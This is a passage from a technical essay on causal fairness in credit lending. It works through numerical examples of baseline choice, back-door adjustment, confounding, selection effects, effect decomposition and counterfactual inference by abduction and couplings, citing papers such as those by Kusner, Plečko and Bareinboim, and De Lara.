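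The lender could do this if it replaced every score by its population-weighted midpoint and still approved only applicants at level 3. In s+, 180 applicants would drop from 3 to 2.6 and lose their loans, while 120 applicants in s− would rise from 2 to 2.6 and still miss the cut-off. Approval rates would be equal at 20 per cent, down from 50 per cent in s+, and nobody in s− would be better off. With a cut-off of 2.5, the same scores would give both groups an approval rate of 50 per cent, and nobody would lose a loan. As a safeguard, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal expected benefits for the groups while leaving no group worse off than it would be without any fairness rule.

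But if the lender has a fixed number of loans, the choice of target makes little difference. Each of these mappings preserves rank within a group, so, apart from ties, the loans go to the applicants who rank highest in their own groups.

The objection applies only when the lender uses the altered scores to make decisions. Lear and Zhang use their baseline as a zero point for measuring gains, so it lowers nobody's credit score.

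### When the baseline cancels

For the difference G_s+ − G_s−, the choice of zero point often does not matter at all. If the gain function is additive, meaning that the gains over successive steps add up to the gain over the whole move, it can be written as g(x, x′) = φ(x′) − φ(x), where φ(x) is the value of being at level x. Suppose the same φ applies to both groups. For any shared baseline B, with X₀ the level at which a person starts,

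G_s = E[φ(X_s)] − E_B[φ(X₀)]

The last term is the same for s+ and s−, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one gain from the other:

G_s+ − G_s− = E[φ(X_s+)] − E[φ(X_s−)]

This holds even if φ gives more weight to progress at high levels than at low ones. If each group has its own function φ_s, the difference contains the further term

−E_B[φ_s+(X₀) − φ_s−(X₀)]

and this varies with the baseline unless the two functions differ only by a constant. An analyst might want separate functions because a lost level does more harm to people with less to fall back on. The last column below counts every move under do(s−) double:

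| Baseline | Mean level | G_s+ | G_s− | Difference, same function | Difference, s− counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2.06 | 0.24 | −0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Advantaged group | 2.30 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Disadvantaged group | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Midpoint, equal weights | 2.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When each group has its own gain function, the estimated gap can double just because the analyst started from s+ instead of s−. Lear and Zhang allow separate functions in their definitions but use a single one in their experiments, so another shared baseline would have given the same difference. Their measure of long-term fairness uses only this difference, so a lender that follows their experiments can train its policy without deciding which starting point is fair. They also suggest that the gain function may need adjusting where groups benefit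 differently from the same decision. If that produced separate functions, the choice of baseline would matter.

The choice of starting point also matters for scores given to individuals. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's score as the prediction they get in the real world minus the one they would get in a fair world. In its invented example, a bank gives Amina a 0.3 chance of repaying a mortgage. Her chance would be 0.97 in a world without gender discrimination, so her score is −0.67. In real mortgage records from Louisiana, non-white applicants had an average score of −0.25. The analyst can choose any fair world in which they can make predictions, and the scores change with that choice.

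Of the two applicants who each outrank 30 per cent of their own group, the one in s− is at level 1 and the one in s+ is at level 2. Their scores, measured in levels, are −1 and 0 against the distribution of s+, −0.5 and 0.5 against the equal-weight midpoint, and 0 and 1 against the distribution of s−. The applicants are one level apart each time, but the applicant in s− could be told that they had lost a whole level, half a level or nothing, depending on the baseline.

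## Estimating the effect of the attribute with the back-door adjustment

If both groups share one additive gain function, the difference between G_s+ and G_s− depends only on P(x | do(s+)) and P(x | do(s−)). The lender cannot run an experiment to find these distributions and has only P(x | s) from its records. Analysts usually use Judea Pearl's back-door criterion to decide when such records are enough to estimate them.

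### The criterion and the formula

A back-door path between the attribute and the qualification is a path with an arrow pointing into the attribute, such as S ← Z → X. It can make the two move together even though S causes nothing along it. Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, state Pearl's criterion in two parts. A set of variables Z satisfies it if:

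1. Z blocks every back-door path between S and X.
2. Z contains nothing that S affects, directly or through other variables.

An analyst blocks the path S ← Z → X by comparing only people who have the same value of Z. If two arrows on a path meet at the same variable, as in S → C ← X, the path is already blocked, and comparing people with the same value of C unblocks it.

When Z satisfies both parts, the back-door formula is

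P(x | do(s)) = Σ_z P(x | s, z) P(z)

To derive it, divide the population by z:

P(x | do(s)) = Σ_z P(x | do(s), z) P(z | do(s))

The second part of the criterion ensures that S doesn't affect Z, so intervening on S doesn't change the distribution of Z, and P(z | do(s)) = P(z). The first part ensures that no back-door path is open among people with the same z. The distribution of X among those who have attribute s is therefore the one we would see if everyone with that z had s, so P(x | do(s), z) = P(x | s, z).

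The distribution in the records has almost the same form:

P(x | s) = Σ_z P(x | s, z) P(z | s)

The back-door formula differs from the direct calculation from the records only in its weights. It weights each value of z by its share of the whole population instead of its share of the group.

### An example with a confounder

Let Z be 1 for applicants born in a prosperous region and 0 for those born in a poor one, with half the applicants in each group. In the prosperous regions 80 per cent of applicants belong to s+, and in the poor regions 40 per cent do, so the overall share is 60 per cent, as before. Let φ(x) = x³, so that levels 1, 2 and 3 map to 1, 8 and 27, and the step from 2 to 3 counts for more than the step from 1 to 2.

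| | Applicants in s+ | Mean φ in s+ | Applicants in s− | Mean φ in s− | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous region (Z = 1) | 400 | 18.5 | 100 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| Poor region (Z = 0) | 200 | 11.3 | 300 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| All, as recorded | 600 | 16.1 | 400 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| All, adjusted for Z | | 14.9 | | 10.1 | 4.8 |

Two thirds of s+ and a quarter of s− come from prosperous regions, so the recorded averages are

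2/3 × 18.5 + 1/3 × 11.3 = 16.1

1/4 × 13.7 + 3/4 × 6.5 = 8.3

The adjustment gives each kind of region its weight in the whole population, which is one half:

0.5 × 18.5 + 0.5 × 11.3 = 14.9

0.5 × 13.7 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 10.1

The gap falls from 7.8 to 4.8. The other 3.0 arises because more members of s+ were born in places where everybody's scores tend to be higher.

Here the gap is 4.8 in both kinds of region, so any set of weights would give the same answer. If the gap had been 6 in the prosperous regions and 3 in the poor ones, the average effect would have been 4.5 over the whole population but 3.75 among members of s−, most of whom come from poor regions. The difference G_s+ − G_s− is the average over the whole population.

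### The assumption of no confounding

Lear and Zhang assume that no variable confounds S and X. There is no back-door path to block, so the empty set satisfies the criterion and the formula reduces to P(x | do(s)) = P(x | s). With the lender's records, they would estimate the difference between the groups' gains at 7.8. They make the same substitution for later periods to estimate how likely a customer is to move from one level to another after a loan decision.

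The assumption holds by design in the paper's simulation, but a real bank has no guarantee that it holds for its customers. The simulation first draws a customer's group and then draws a credit score from that group's distribution, so nothing can influence both the group and the score.

Starting both groups from the shared baseline removes their difference at t = 0, whatever caused it, but doesn't adjust for confounding in the next step. The back-door criterion applies to that step, where the analyst must use records to estimate the distributions that do(s+) and do(s−) would produce. If region of birth confounds the attribute, an analyst who moves both groups from the baseline to P(x | s) will still count the whole 7.8 as the attribute's effect.

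A lender that suspects a confounder but never recorded it cannot use the back-door formula. It might instead try the front-door adjustment, which uses variables that lie between the attribute and the qualification. The analyst estimates the attribute's effect on these intermediate variables, then their effect on the qualification, and combines the two. In its basic form, the method requires the intermediate variables to carry the attribute's entire effect. Shah and colleagues relax some of the usual requirements and use the method to estimate the total effect of a sensitive attribute in German credit data. Their version still requires the analyst to know and observe everything that the attribute directly affects, which is difficult when the attribute is race or sex. If the lender can't meet this requirement, it can use sensitivity analysis to see how much a hidden confounder could change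 the estimate.

### What can confound an attribute fixed at birth

An attribute that people have from birth can be confounded, even though nothing in their lives comes before it. Almost nothing confounds sex, however, and Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, are willing to treat sex at birth in a whole population as something like a large randomised trial.

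They refuse to do so for race. They point out that in America and many other Western countries, a child's race is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood at the time of birth. The child's race did not cause any of these. The parents' ancestry, and the history that goes with it, influenced both the child's race and the home the child was born into. Adding the parents' race to the list of protected attributes doesn't solve the problem, because their race was correlated with the same features one generation earlier.

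Region can confound even the effect of sex. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give the example of China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and visibly shifted the sex ratio towards males. If city children also earn more as adults, an effect of sex estimated by comparing men's and women's incomes would include part of the advantage of growing up in a city.

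Birth cohort can have a similar effect. Suppose that immigration has made s− a larger share of each new generation. Members of s− will then be younger on average, and young people have short credit histories, which lower their scores. The lender should therefore compare applicants of the same age to estimate the effect of the attribute.

### Selection into the records

A lender's records leave out everyone who never applied. This can create an association between group and score even when the two have no common cause.

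Suppose the attribute has no effect on scores. Each group has 800 people, half at level 1 and half at level 3. Everyone in s+ applies for a loan, but half of the level 1 people in s− expect a refusal and do not apply. The s+ records then contain 400 people at each level, with a mean of 2.00. The s− records contain 200 people at level 1 and 400 at level 3, with a mean of 2.33, so s− appears to be a third of a level ahead. Adjusting for region or age would not remove this difference, because it comes from who applied.

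Fawkes and colleagues analyse this problem using a condition called ignorability, which holds when the counterfactual qualification X_s is independent of people's actual attribute. A randomised trial guarantees ignorability because it assigns treatment at random. Under this condition, the members of s− would have had the same average qualification as the members of s+ if they had belonged to s+. Most causal models in the fairness literature imply ignorability because they assume that the attribute shares no causes with the other variables and that the background variables are independent of one another.

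In the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, ignorability would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of grades and test scores as the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues imagine the same data from the 1950s. Most of the men would probably not have gone to college had they been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare. In another example, the attribute is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who earns good enough grades to apply anyway is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have outdone most other applicants. A model that assumes ignorability would instead predict that they would have had the grades of an average applicant without the disability.

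They prove that a model of the usual kind can produce the correct counterfactuals for the people in a dataset only if ignorability holds among those people as well as in the general population. They accept three possible defences of the assumption that it holds in the dataset: the dataset covers the whole population, as a census does; the researchers drew people from the population at random; or the ways in which the attribute and the qualifications influence selection cancel exactly. It is hard to see how anyone could argue for the third in practice.

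Fawkes and colleagues also derive a test of ignorability among those selected, which some datasets fail. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use to predict incomes, comes from US census records, and women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be in it. Ignorability would require each woman's chance of inclusion to be 0.48 times the chance she would have had as a man, so her chance could not exceed 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who met fixed conditions, such as working at least some hours and earning more than 100 dollars, so a woman who met them was certain to be included. Therefore, no model of the usual kind can give the correct counterfactuals for this dataset. A dataset that passes the test may still violate ignorability in ways the test does not detect.

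The lender has none of the three defences, because people decide whether to apply partly by guessing how their scores will look. Scores for people who never applied, perhaps from a credit bureau, would help the lender more than any adjustment to its existing records.

### Adjusting for an effect of the attribute

The second part of the criterion rules out adjusting for any variable in the records that the attribute affects, even if the analyst wants to compare like with like.

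Suppose membership of s− makes it harder to get a home in a neighbourhood with good schools and banks. Whatever their region of birth, 70 per cent of s+ and 30 per cent of s− live in such neighbourhoods, and living in one adds 6 to a person's φ on average. The attribute's effect through neighbourhood is then 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is half of its total effect of 4.8. If the lender compares only applicants with the same region of birth and the same neighbourhood, it will find only the other 2.4, because it has held fixed one of the ways in which the attribute does harm.

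The same calculation would be correct if neighbourhood were a confounder. Plečko and Bareinboim list the zip code among their examples of confounders, as a variable that the attribute does not affect. The lender's estimate is either 2.4 or 4.8, depending on whether neighbourhood is treated as a confounder or as a variable that the attribute affects, and the records are the same in both cases. Knowing which date the address comes from can help decide between them. A person's race or sex cannot have influenced where their parents lived before the birth, but it may well influence where that person lives at 40.

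Adjusting for an effect of the attribute can also make a comparison misleading. In the Berkeley admissions data, the gap between men and women vanished within departments, but the choice of department is itself an effect of sex. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* recounts that William Kruskal objected to the original analysis, led by Peter Bickel, because comparing applicants within departments leads to wrong conclusions if something unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the admission decision.

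School preparation could be such a cause. If men applied to physics whether or not their schools prepared them well, while women applied only if they were very well prepared, the women applying would be better prepared than the men, and equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for an unrecorded cause of this kind and replaces the comparison within departments with a test based on inequalities that Pearl published in 1995.

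### Missing combinations of attribute and confounder

The back-door formula uses P(x | s, z) for every combination of s and z, so at every value of Z, some people must have each value of the attribute. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, or positivity.

Suppose that all 500 applicants from prosperous regions had belonged to s+, with the same average φ of 18.5. The lender would then have no average for members of s− from those regions, in place of the 13.7 in the earlier table. Since φ lies between 1 and 27, the average under do(s−) could be anything from 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.75 to 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 16.75. Subtracting these from 14.9 puts the adjusted gap anywhere between −1.85 and 11.15, so the lender could not tell from the records which group the attribute favours.

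The lender could estimate the missing average score for s− in prosperous regions by assuming that a prosperous region adds as much to scores in s− as in s+. The average for s− in poor regions is 6.5, and the difference between regions in s+ is 7.2, so the estimate would again be 13.7. But nothing in the records would support that assumption. The lender could instead estimate the effect only for people from poor regions, where both groups are present. The result would again be 4.8, but it would not cover the other half of the applicants.

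A rare combination causes a milder form of the same problem. One way to adjust is to weight each applicant by 1 / P(s | z), the inverse of the probability of their attribute given their region. In the original example, each of the 100 members of s− from prosperous regions gets a weight of 5, so together they represent all 500 people from those regions. If only five of the 500 were members of s−, each would get a weight of 100, and one unusual applicant could shift the result.

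Each confounder that the lender adds helps protect against confounding but also divides the applicants into smaller cells, which leaves fewer applicants to compare in each cell. With many confounders, the lender has to use statistical models instead of a table. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of who has which attribute. With enough data, the estimate is right if either model is right, but these estimators still require overlap.

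### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The back-door adjustment separates the part of the gap that the attribute caused from the rest. Plečko and Bareinboim divide an observed gap into three parts. They sort the other variables into confounders, which the attribute does not affect, and mediators, which it may affect. In the lender's example, region of birth is a confounder and neighbourhood is a mediator. They prove that the analyst does not need to know how the arrows run within either set, which makes the model much easier to draw. The analyst must still assume that no hidden common causes link the outcome, the mediators and the rest of the model.

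The direct effect compares two interventions. The first sets the attribute to s+ but gives people the neighbourhoods they would have had under s−. The second sets the attribute to s− for every purpose. The indirect effect keeps the attribute at s+ but changes people's neighbourhoods from those they would have had under s+ to those they would have had under s−. This change is towards the disadvantaged group, so the effect is negative here, and the formula subtracts it. The spurious effect of each value s is the average under do(s) minus the average among people who already have s.

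If the attribute is s+ and the neighbourhoods are those of s−, the average φ is 12.5. The lender's gap then divides as follows:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 − 10.1 | 2.4 |
| Indirect, through neighbourhood | −(12.5 − 14.9) | 2.4 |
| Spurious, through region of birth | (10.1 − 8.3) − (14.9 − 16.1) | 3.0 |
| Observed gap | 16.1 − 8.3 | 7.8 |

Plečko and Bareinboim connect these parts to two doctrines in discrimination law. Disparate treatment concerns decisions that use the protected attribute itself, which corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a group, and it can involve the indirect and spurious effects as well. They imagine a university where men are 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted. In one model, the university ignores sex, but men apply more often to departments that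 admit more people. In another, the university favours men by 14 points. A court that saw only the overall gap couldn't tell which model was correct.

Discrimination can exist even when the total effect is zero. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, the women at a company do their jobs better than the men, which should earn them one unit more in pay, but the executive who sets salaries gives men an extra unit. Every employee would earn the same salary as now if their sex were different, so the company satisfies counterfactual fairness although it underpays women for their work. G_s+ and G_s− measure total effects, so they would also miss effects that cancel in this way.

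A direct effect can also average out to zero. In a second example, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero. Among women, the average is between 3 and 4 points, because the female applicants are more often young. The analyst finds the full 20-point effects only by looking at each age group separately.

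Which parts the lender can estimate depends on which variables share a hidden cause. If something unrecorded affects both neighbourhood and credit score, the lender can still estimate the total and spurious parts, but it needs further assumptions to separate the direct effect from the indirect one. If something unrecorded affects both the attribute and the score, and the attribute also affects the score directly, Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the lender cannot estimate any of the parts from the records.

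Plečko and Bareinboim nevertheless object to models that rule out confounding of the attribute from the start. Kusner and colleagues' requirement of ancestral closure does this by treating the attribute's causes as protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim call this requirement very stringent and hard to verify. They tested two datasets that fairness researchers often use. Sex was associated with age and race in the Adult data, and race was associated with age and sex in COMPAS, which holds criminal justice records from Florida. Neither dataset recorded anything that could explain these associations. Their models therefore include a two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders to represent an association of unknown origin. With this arrow, an analyst can acknowledge, for instance, that race and place of residence are associated without claiming that either causes the other.

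The association between the attribute and the confounders could also come from selection. Plečko and Bareinboim show that if people entered the data according to their attribute and the confounders, their three-way split gives the same numbers and only the interpretation of the spurious part changes. This result applies to a lender that advertised mainly in prosperous regions, but not to one where people didn't apply because of their own low scores.

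A spurious effect in this sense can still be harmful. Banks in some American cities used to refuse loans in districts where minorities lived, a practice known as redlining. If the lender turned people down for being born in a poor region, members of s− would be refused more often than members of s+, even if their attribute had never affected their scores. The 3.0 does not belong in an estimate of the attribute's causal effect, but a court or regulator might still hold the lender responsible for it.

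## Inferring one person's counterfactual qualification by abduction

With the back-door adjustment, the lender can estimate the distribution of scores under each intervention, but it still doesn't know what score any one applicant would have had. G_s averages the value of moves from a person's observed X to the same person's X_s, so the analyst has to work out X_s for each applicant. Most of the following examples assume that nothing confounds the attribute.

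### Abduction, action and prediction

Kusner and colleagues take a three-step procedure from Pearl. To see it at work, suppose that credit scores follow the equation

X = 620 + 60·S + U

where S is 1 for members of s+ and 0 for members of s−. Maya belongs to s− and has a score of 590.

1. Abduction infers her background variable from what the lender observed. Since 590 = 620 + U, her U is −30.
2. Action replaces the equation for S with S = 1.
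3. Prediction solves the remaining equation with her own U, so X_s+ = 620 + 60 − 30 = 650.

Here a single value of U fits the evidence. Often many values do, and in abduction the analyst then updates a prior distribution for U on the evidence. This gives a probability distribution over the values of U, and so the counterfactual score has a distribution too.

The lender's three-level table is a case of this kind. Let U be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose that people in s− are at level 1 if their U is at most 0.5, at level 2 if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and at level 3 above that. In s+ the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.5. These rules reproduce both rows of the table. If an applicant in s− is at level 1, the lender learns only that their U is between 0 and 0.5. With the attribute set to s+, the applicant would still be at level 1 if their U were in the lowest two fifths of that range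 and at level 2 otherwise, so X_s+ is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6.

### Two applicants with the same score

Matching Maya to an applicant in the other group with the same score cannot replace the model, because the attribute itself changes the score. Omar belongs to s+ and, like Maya, has a score of 590. Solving 590 = 620 + 60 + U gives U = −90 for Omar, while Maya's U is −30. Their scores are equal only because the attribute added 60 points to his.

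Kusner and colleagues make the point with the equation X = A + U, where A is the attribute, and a predictor equal to λU. Among people with the same X = x, those with A = a have U = x − a, and those with A = a′ have U = x − a′. Their predictions differ by

λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a)

The predictor is counterfactually fair because changing a person's attribute would leave U, and therefore their prediction, unchanged. With λ equal to one half, Maya's prediction is −15 and Omar's is −45, and each would keep that prediction in the other group. An auditor who compared applicants with equal scores would mistake the 30-point difference for an effect of the attribute and accuse the lender of favouring s−.

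### Residuals

Maya's calculation works for any model in which the background variable simply adds to the score. If X = m(S) + U and m(s) is the average score in group s, then a person's U is their residual, the distance between their score and their group's average. Their counterfactual score is

X_s′ = x − m(s) + m(s′)

The analyst doesn't need to know where the true zero of U lies. Adding 10 to both group averages and subtracting 10 from everybody's U would fit the same data, and the 10s would cancel in the formula. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting counterfactuals, proves more generally that additive mechanisms that fit the same observations can differ only by constants, so the individual counterfactual is the same in all of them.

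This inference assumes that the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If U is independent of the attribute, the residuals must then have the same distribution in both groups, so a difference between those distributions would contradict the assumption.

The lender's table fails this test. The group means are 2.3 and 1.7, so the residuals are −1.3, −0.3 and 0.7 in s+ and −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3 in s−. The method would also raise an applicant in s− from level 3 to level 3.6, which doesn't exist.

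### Quantile matching

Zhang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the outcome depends on one background variable and strictly increases with it for every value of the attribute. The attribute can then shift some people's outcomes more than others'.

Suppose that credit scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with a mean of 620 and a standard deviation of 60 in s−, and a mean of 680 and a standard deviation of 40 in s+. An applicant in s− with a score of 560 outranks 16 per cent of that group. A score of 640 outranks the same share of s+, so the applicant's X_s+ is 640, a rise of 80. An applicant in s− with a score of 680 outranks 84 per cent of the group, so their X_s+ is 720, a rise of 40. The residual method would raise both scores by 60.

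If F_s(x) is the share of group s with a score of x or less, the rule is

X_s′ = F_s′⁻¹(F_s(x))

Matching ranks works because the score always rises with U. The applicant's rank by score in s− is therefore also their rank by U, and the same holds in s+ for a person with the applicant's U. As long as nothing confounds the attribute, U has the same distribution in both groups, so the two ranks are equal.

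In an additive model, the score also rises with U, so quantile matching works wherever residuals do. Zhang and colleagues apply it period by period to patients whom software treats repeatedly. When a score also depends on other variables, the analyst must estimate quantiles among people with the same values of those variables. Standard quantile regression can do this, but it may need a separate model for each quantile level and can produce scores outside the possible range. Zhang and colleagues suggest forests of decision trees or neural networks as more flexible alternatives.

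With only three levels, many applicants tie, so the score can't strictly increase with U. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, make discrete data continuous by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each value, so the recorded value is the whole-number part of the result. For the lender, this spreads the 200 applicants at level 1 in s− evenly over the bottom half of their group. About 80 of them land in the bottom fifth, which corresponds to level 1 in s+, and the other 120 move to level 2, matching the earlier probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. But the noise contains no information about the applicants, so the lender can't tell which 80 would have stayed at level 1.

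Quantile matching requires a single background variable and can fail when there are more. Suppose scores depend on diligence and family connections, but connections help only members of s+. A diligent applicant without connections could then rank near the top of s− but only in the middle of s+. Quantile matching would overestimate that applicant's X_s+, even with perfect estimates of both groups' distributions.

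### Latent variables in the law school study

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues sorted the assumptions an analyst might make into three levels and considered each for predicting first-year grades in their law school survey.

Level 1 uses only observed variables that the attribute doesn't affect. It requires a partial ordering of causes and effects but no structural equations. Kusner and colleagues could not use it here because they believed that race and sex had biased every score in the survey.

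Level 2 postulates a hidden variable that affects the observed ones with some randomness. In the survey example, this variable is knowledge, which is given a standard normal distribution. College grades and first-year grades follow normal distributions, and the entrance score follows a Poisson distribution, each depending on knowledge, race and sex. Sampling software infers a distribution of knowledge for each student, which is used to predict first-year grades.

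As a simplified example of this kind of abduction, suppose that, after removing the effects of race and sex, each score equals knowledge plus independent luck, both standard normal. If a student scores 2, the best estimate of their knowledge is 1, because on average half of the score is luck, and the variance is 1/2. If a second score is also 2, the estimate rises to 4/3 and the variance falls to 1/3. More scores would reduce the variance further, but never to zero.

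Level 3 assumes that each score is a linear function of race and sex plus an independent error. Kusner and colleagues computed each student's residuals for college grades and entrance scores, and predicted first-year grades from these. They trained every predictor on 80 per cent of the students and tested it on the rest:

| Predictor of first-year grades | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
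| Race and sex omitted | 0.894 |
| Additive residuals (level 3) | 0.918 |
| Latent knowledge (level 2) | 0.929 |

The residuals predicted students' actual grades slightly better than knowledge did, which Kusner and colleagues attribute to the stronger assumptions at level 3. But nobody observed the grades students would have got with a different race or sex, so the lower error is not evidence that the residuals were closer to the students' true background variables.

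### Deep structural causal models

To compute X_s, Lear and Zhang use a procedure from *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020). The procedure keeps Pearl's three steps but uses neural networks for the structural equations. Pawlowski and colleagues wanted to compute counterfactuals for images such as brain scans, which are too complicated for a regression. They assume the noise variables are independent of each other and there is no unobserved confounding.

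What abduction can recover depends on the kind of network. A normalising flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns simple random noise, written ε, into data. It takes the variable's direct causes as further inputs, so that x = f(ε; s). For a single score, the probability density of the data is

p(x | s) = p(ε) / |f′(ε; s)|, with ε = f⁻¹(x; s)

The analyst trains the network to maximize the probability of the observed scores under this formula. Abduction then runs the chain backwards to get ε, and prediction runs it forwards with the new attribute. The simplest flow, x = μ_s + σ_s·ε, reproduces the earlier example. For the applicant with 560 points, ε = (560 − 620)/60 = −1, and X_s+ = 680 − 40 = 640.

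For a single continuous score, any flow that increases with ε and fits the data perfectly gives the same result as quantile matching. A neural network is useful when a qualification has many components or many causes.

Flows need a lot of computation for large images, because every function in the chain has to work on full-size data. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore also use variational models, which divide the noise into two parts, z and u. A network called a decoder turns z and the attribute into a mean and a spread, and u determines where the observed value lies around that mean. The decoder isn't invertible, so many values of z could have produced the same x, and computing their exact distribution is usually infeasible. A second network, the encoder, learns to approximate that distribution with a simple one. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *From Identifiable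 Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* that the analyst can't compute the likelihood of the data in such a model either, so they train the model by maximising a lower bound on that likelihood.

To get a counterfactual, the analyst draws z from the encoder's distribution, solves exactly for the u that goes with it, and passes both through the model with the new attribute. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for X_s′. If the spread is constant, each draw simplifies to

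X_s′ = x + μ(z; s′) − μ(z; s)

This is the residual formula, except that the shift now depends on z, so an error in the encoder carries into the counterfactual. Suppose that moving to s+ adds 40 points for one type of applicant and 80 for another, and that, given an applicant's score, the first type is 90 per cent likely. The expected shift is 44 points. If the encoder treats both types as equally likely, the estimated shift will be 60 points.

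Pawlowski and colleagues describe a third kind of model, trained against a network that classifies data as real or generated. Its encoder also recovers the noise only approximately, and they didn't test it.

A flow recovers exactly the noise that its fitted equations imply, but that noise is the applicant's real background variable only if those equations are right. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) object that several models of this type, including the 2020 one, offer no way to establish that the data determine their counterfactuals, and so can't support causal claims. Glocker also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

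### Couplings that fit the same data

A coupling is a rule that says which counterfactual qualification goes with which observed one. The table shows three for members of s− under do(s+), with probabilities in brackets:

| Observed level in s− | Share of s− | Rank preserved | Independent | Rank reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 (0.4) or 2 (0.6) | 1 (0.2), 2 (0.3) or 3 (0.5) | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 (0.2), 2 (0.3) or 3 (0.5) | 2 |
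| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 (0.2), 2 (0.3) or 3 (0.5) | 1 |

Under the independent coupling, a person's level in one group gives no information about their level in the other. A structural model produces this coupling if each person has two independent background variables, one that determines their score in s+ and one that determines their score in s−.

Every coupling produces the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which is P(x | do(s+)), when weighted by the shares in the second column. All three models also reproduce the lender's records and give an average rise of 0.6 of a level. Even a randomised experiment could not distinguish them. But an applicant at level 3 would certainly keep that level if ranks stayed the same, would have an even chance of dropping under the independent coupling, and would certainly fall to level 1 if ranks reversed.

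One might hope that the simplest model is the right one. In this example, the simplest equations belong to the reversed coupling. Let V be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let

X = 2 + V in s+

X = 2 − V in s−

These two lines fit the table perfectly, so any reason to reject them must come from beliefs about credit rather than from the records. The lines imply that whatever raises a person's score in one group lowers it in the other, which few lenders would believe.

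*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) treats the unknown part of a causal model as a distribution over functions from cause to effect. This distribution determines every counterfactual, but different distributions can fit the same observational and interventional data. For the lender, each function is a pair of levels, one for each value of the attribute. There are nine possible pairs, whose probabilities sum to 1, so eight numbers are unknown. The two groups' distributions fix two numbers each. The remaining four can vary within limits, and larger samples don't help to determine them.

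*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a more general result about models that predict the consequences of actions. If we take a model that fits the data and relabel its noise separately in each context, without changing the noise's distribution, the new model fits just as well but can give different counterfactuals. In the lender's case, replacing U with 1 − U only for members of s+ turns the rank-preserving coupling into the reversed one.

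*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example with continuous outcomes. In an imaginary randomised trial, patients' health after treatment follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of about 7.8 for a dose of 4 and 9.7 for a dose of 6. Alice received a dose of 4 and her health score was 5, far below average. If patients keep the same rank at both doses, a dose of 6 would have given her 6.9. If the ranks reverse, it would have given her 12.6. In a third model, where a patient's outcomes at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.6, her expected score would have been about 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The trial's results are equally compatible with all three models.

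De Lara concludes that analysts choose the coupling rather than estimate it. He proposes writing the model in two parts, one for the distributions under each intervention and one for the coupling. Experiments can often test the first part but not the second. The analyst could then change the coupling without changing the distributions. In ordinary structural equations, the choice of coupling is easy to miss. For example, an additive model commits the analyst to preserving ranks, even though it looks generic.

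The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that untestable counterfactuals are metaphysical and that causal analysis should do without them. De Lara replies that ideas such as harm and individual fairness depend on them, and that French law recognises fairness only at the individual level. Kusner and colleagues point out that an analyst might accept a fairness criterion that uses only average effects in the belief that no large harms and benefits to individuals are cancelling out. That belief is itself a counterfactual claim.

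I think De Lara is right that the coupling is a choice, though some choices are easier to defend than others. A lender could argue for preserving ranks because the habits that help people repay loans are much the same in both groups. The independent coupling is harder to defend, since it implies that diligence, health and everything else about a person have no influence on their score that carries over from one world to the other. The true coupling may well lie between the two.

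Routine checks on a fitted model don't show whether its counterfactuals are correct. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measure whether setting a variable to its actual value returns the original data, whether an intervention produces the intended change, and whether undoing it restores the starting point. For continuous scores, a model that reverses ranks can pass all three checks. They warn that good results on these measures are not evidence of causal validity.

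### Assumptions that identify the counterfactual

A counterfactual is identifiable under a set of assumptions if every model that satisfies them and fits the data gives the same answer. Researchers have recently looked for the weakest assumptions that make counterfactuals identifiable.

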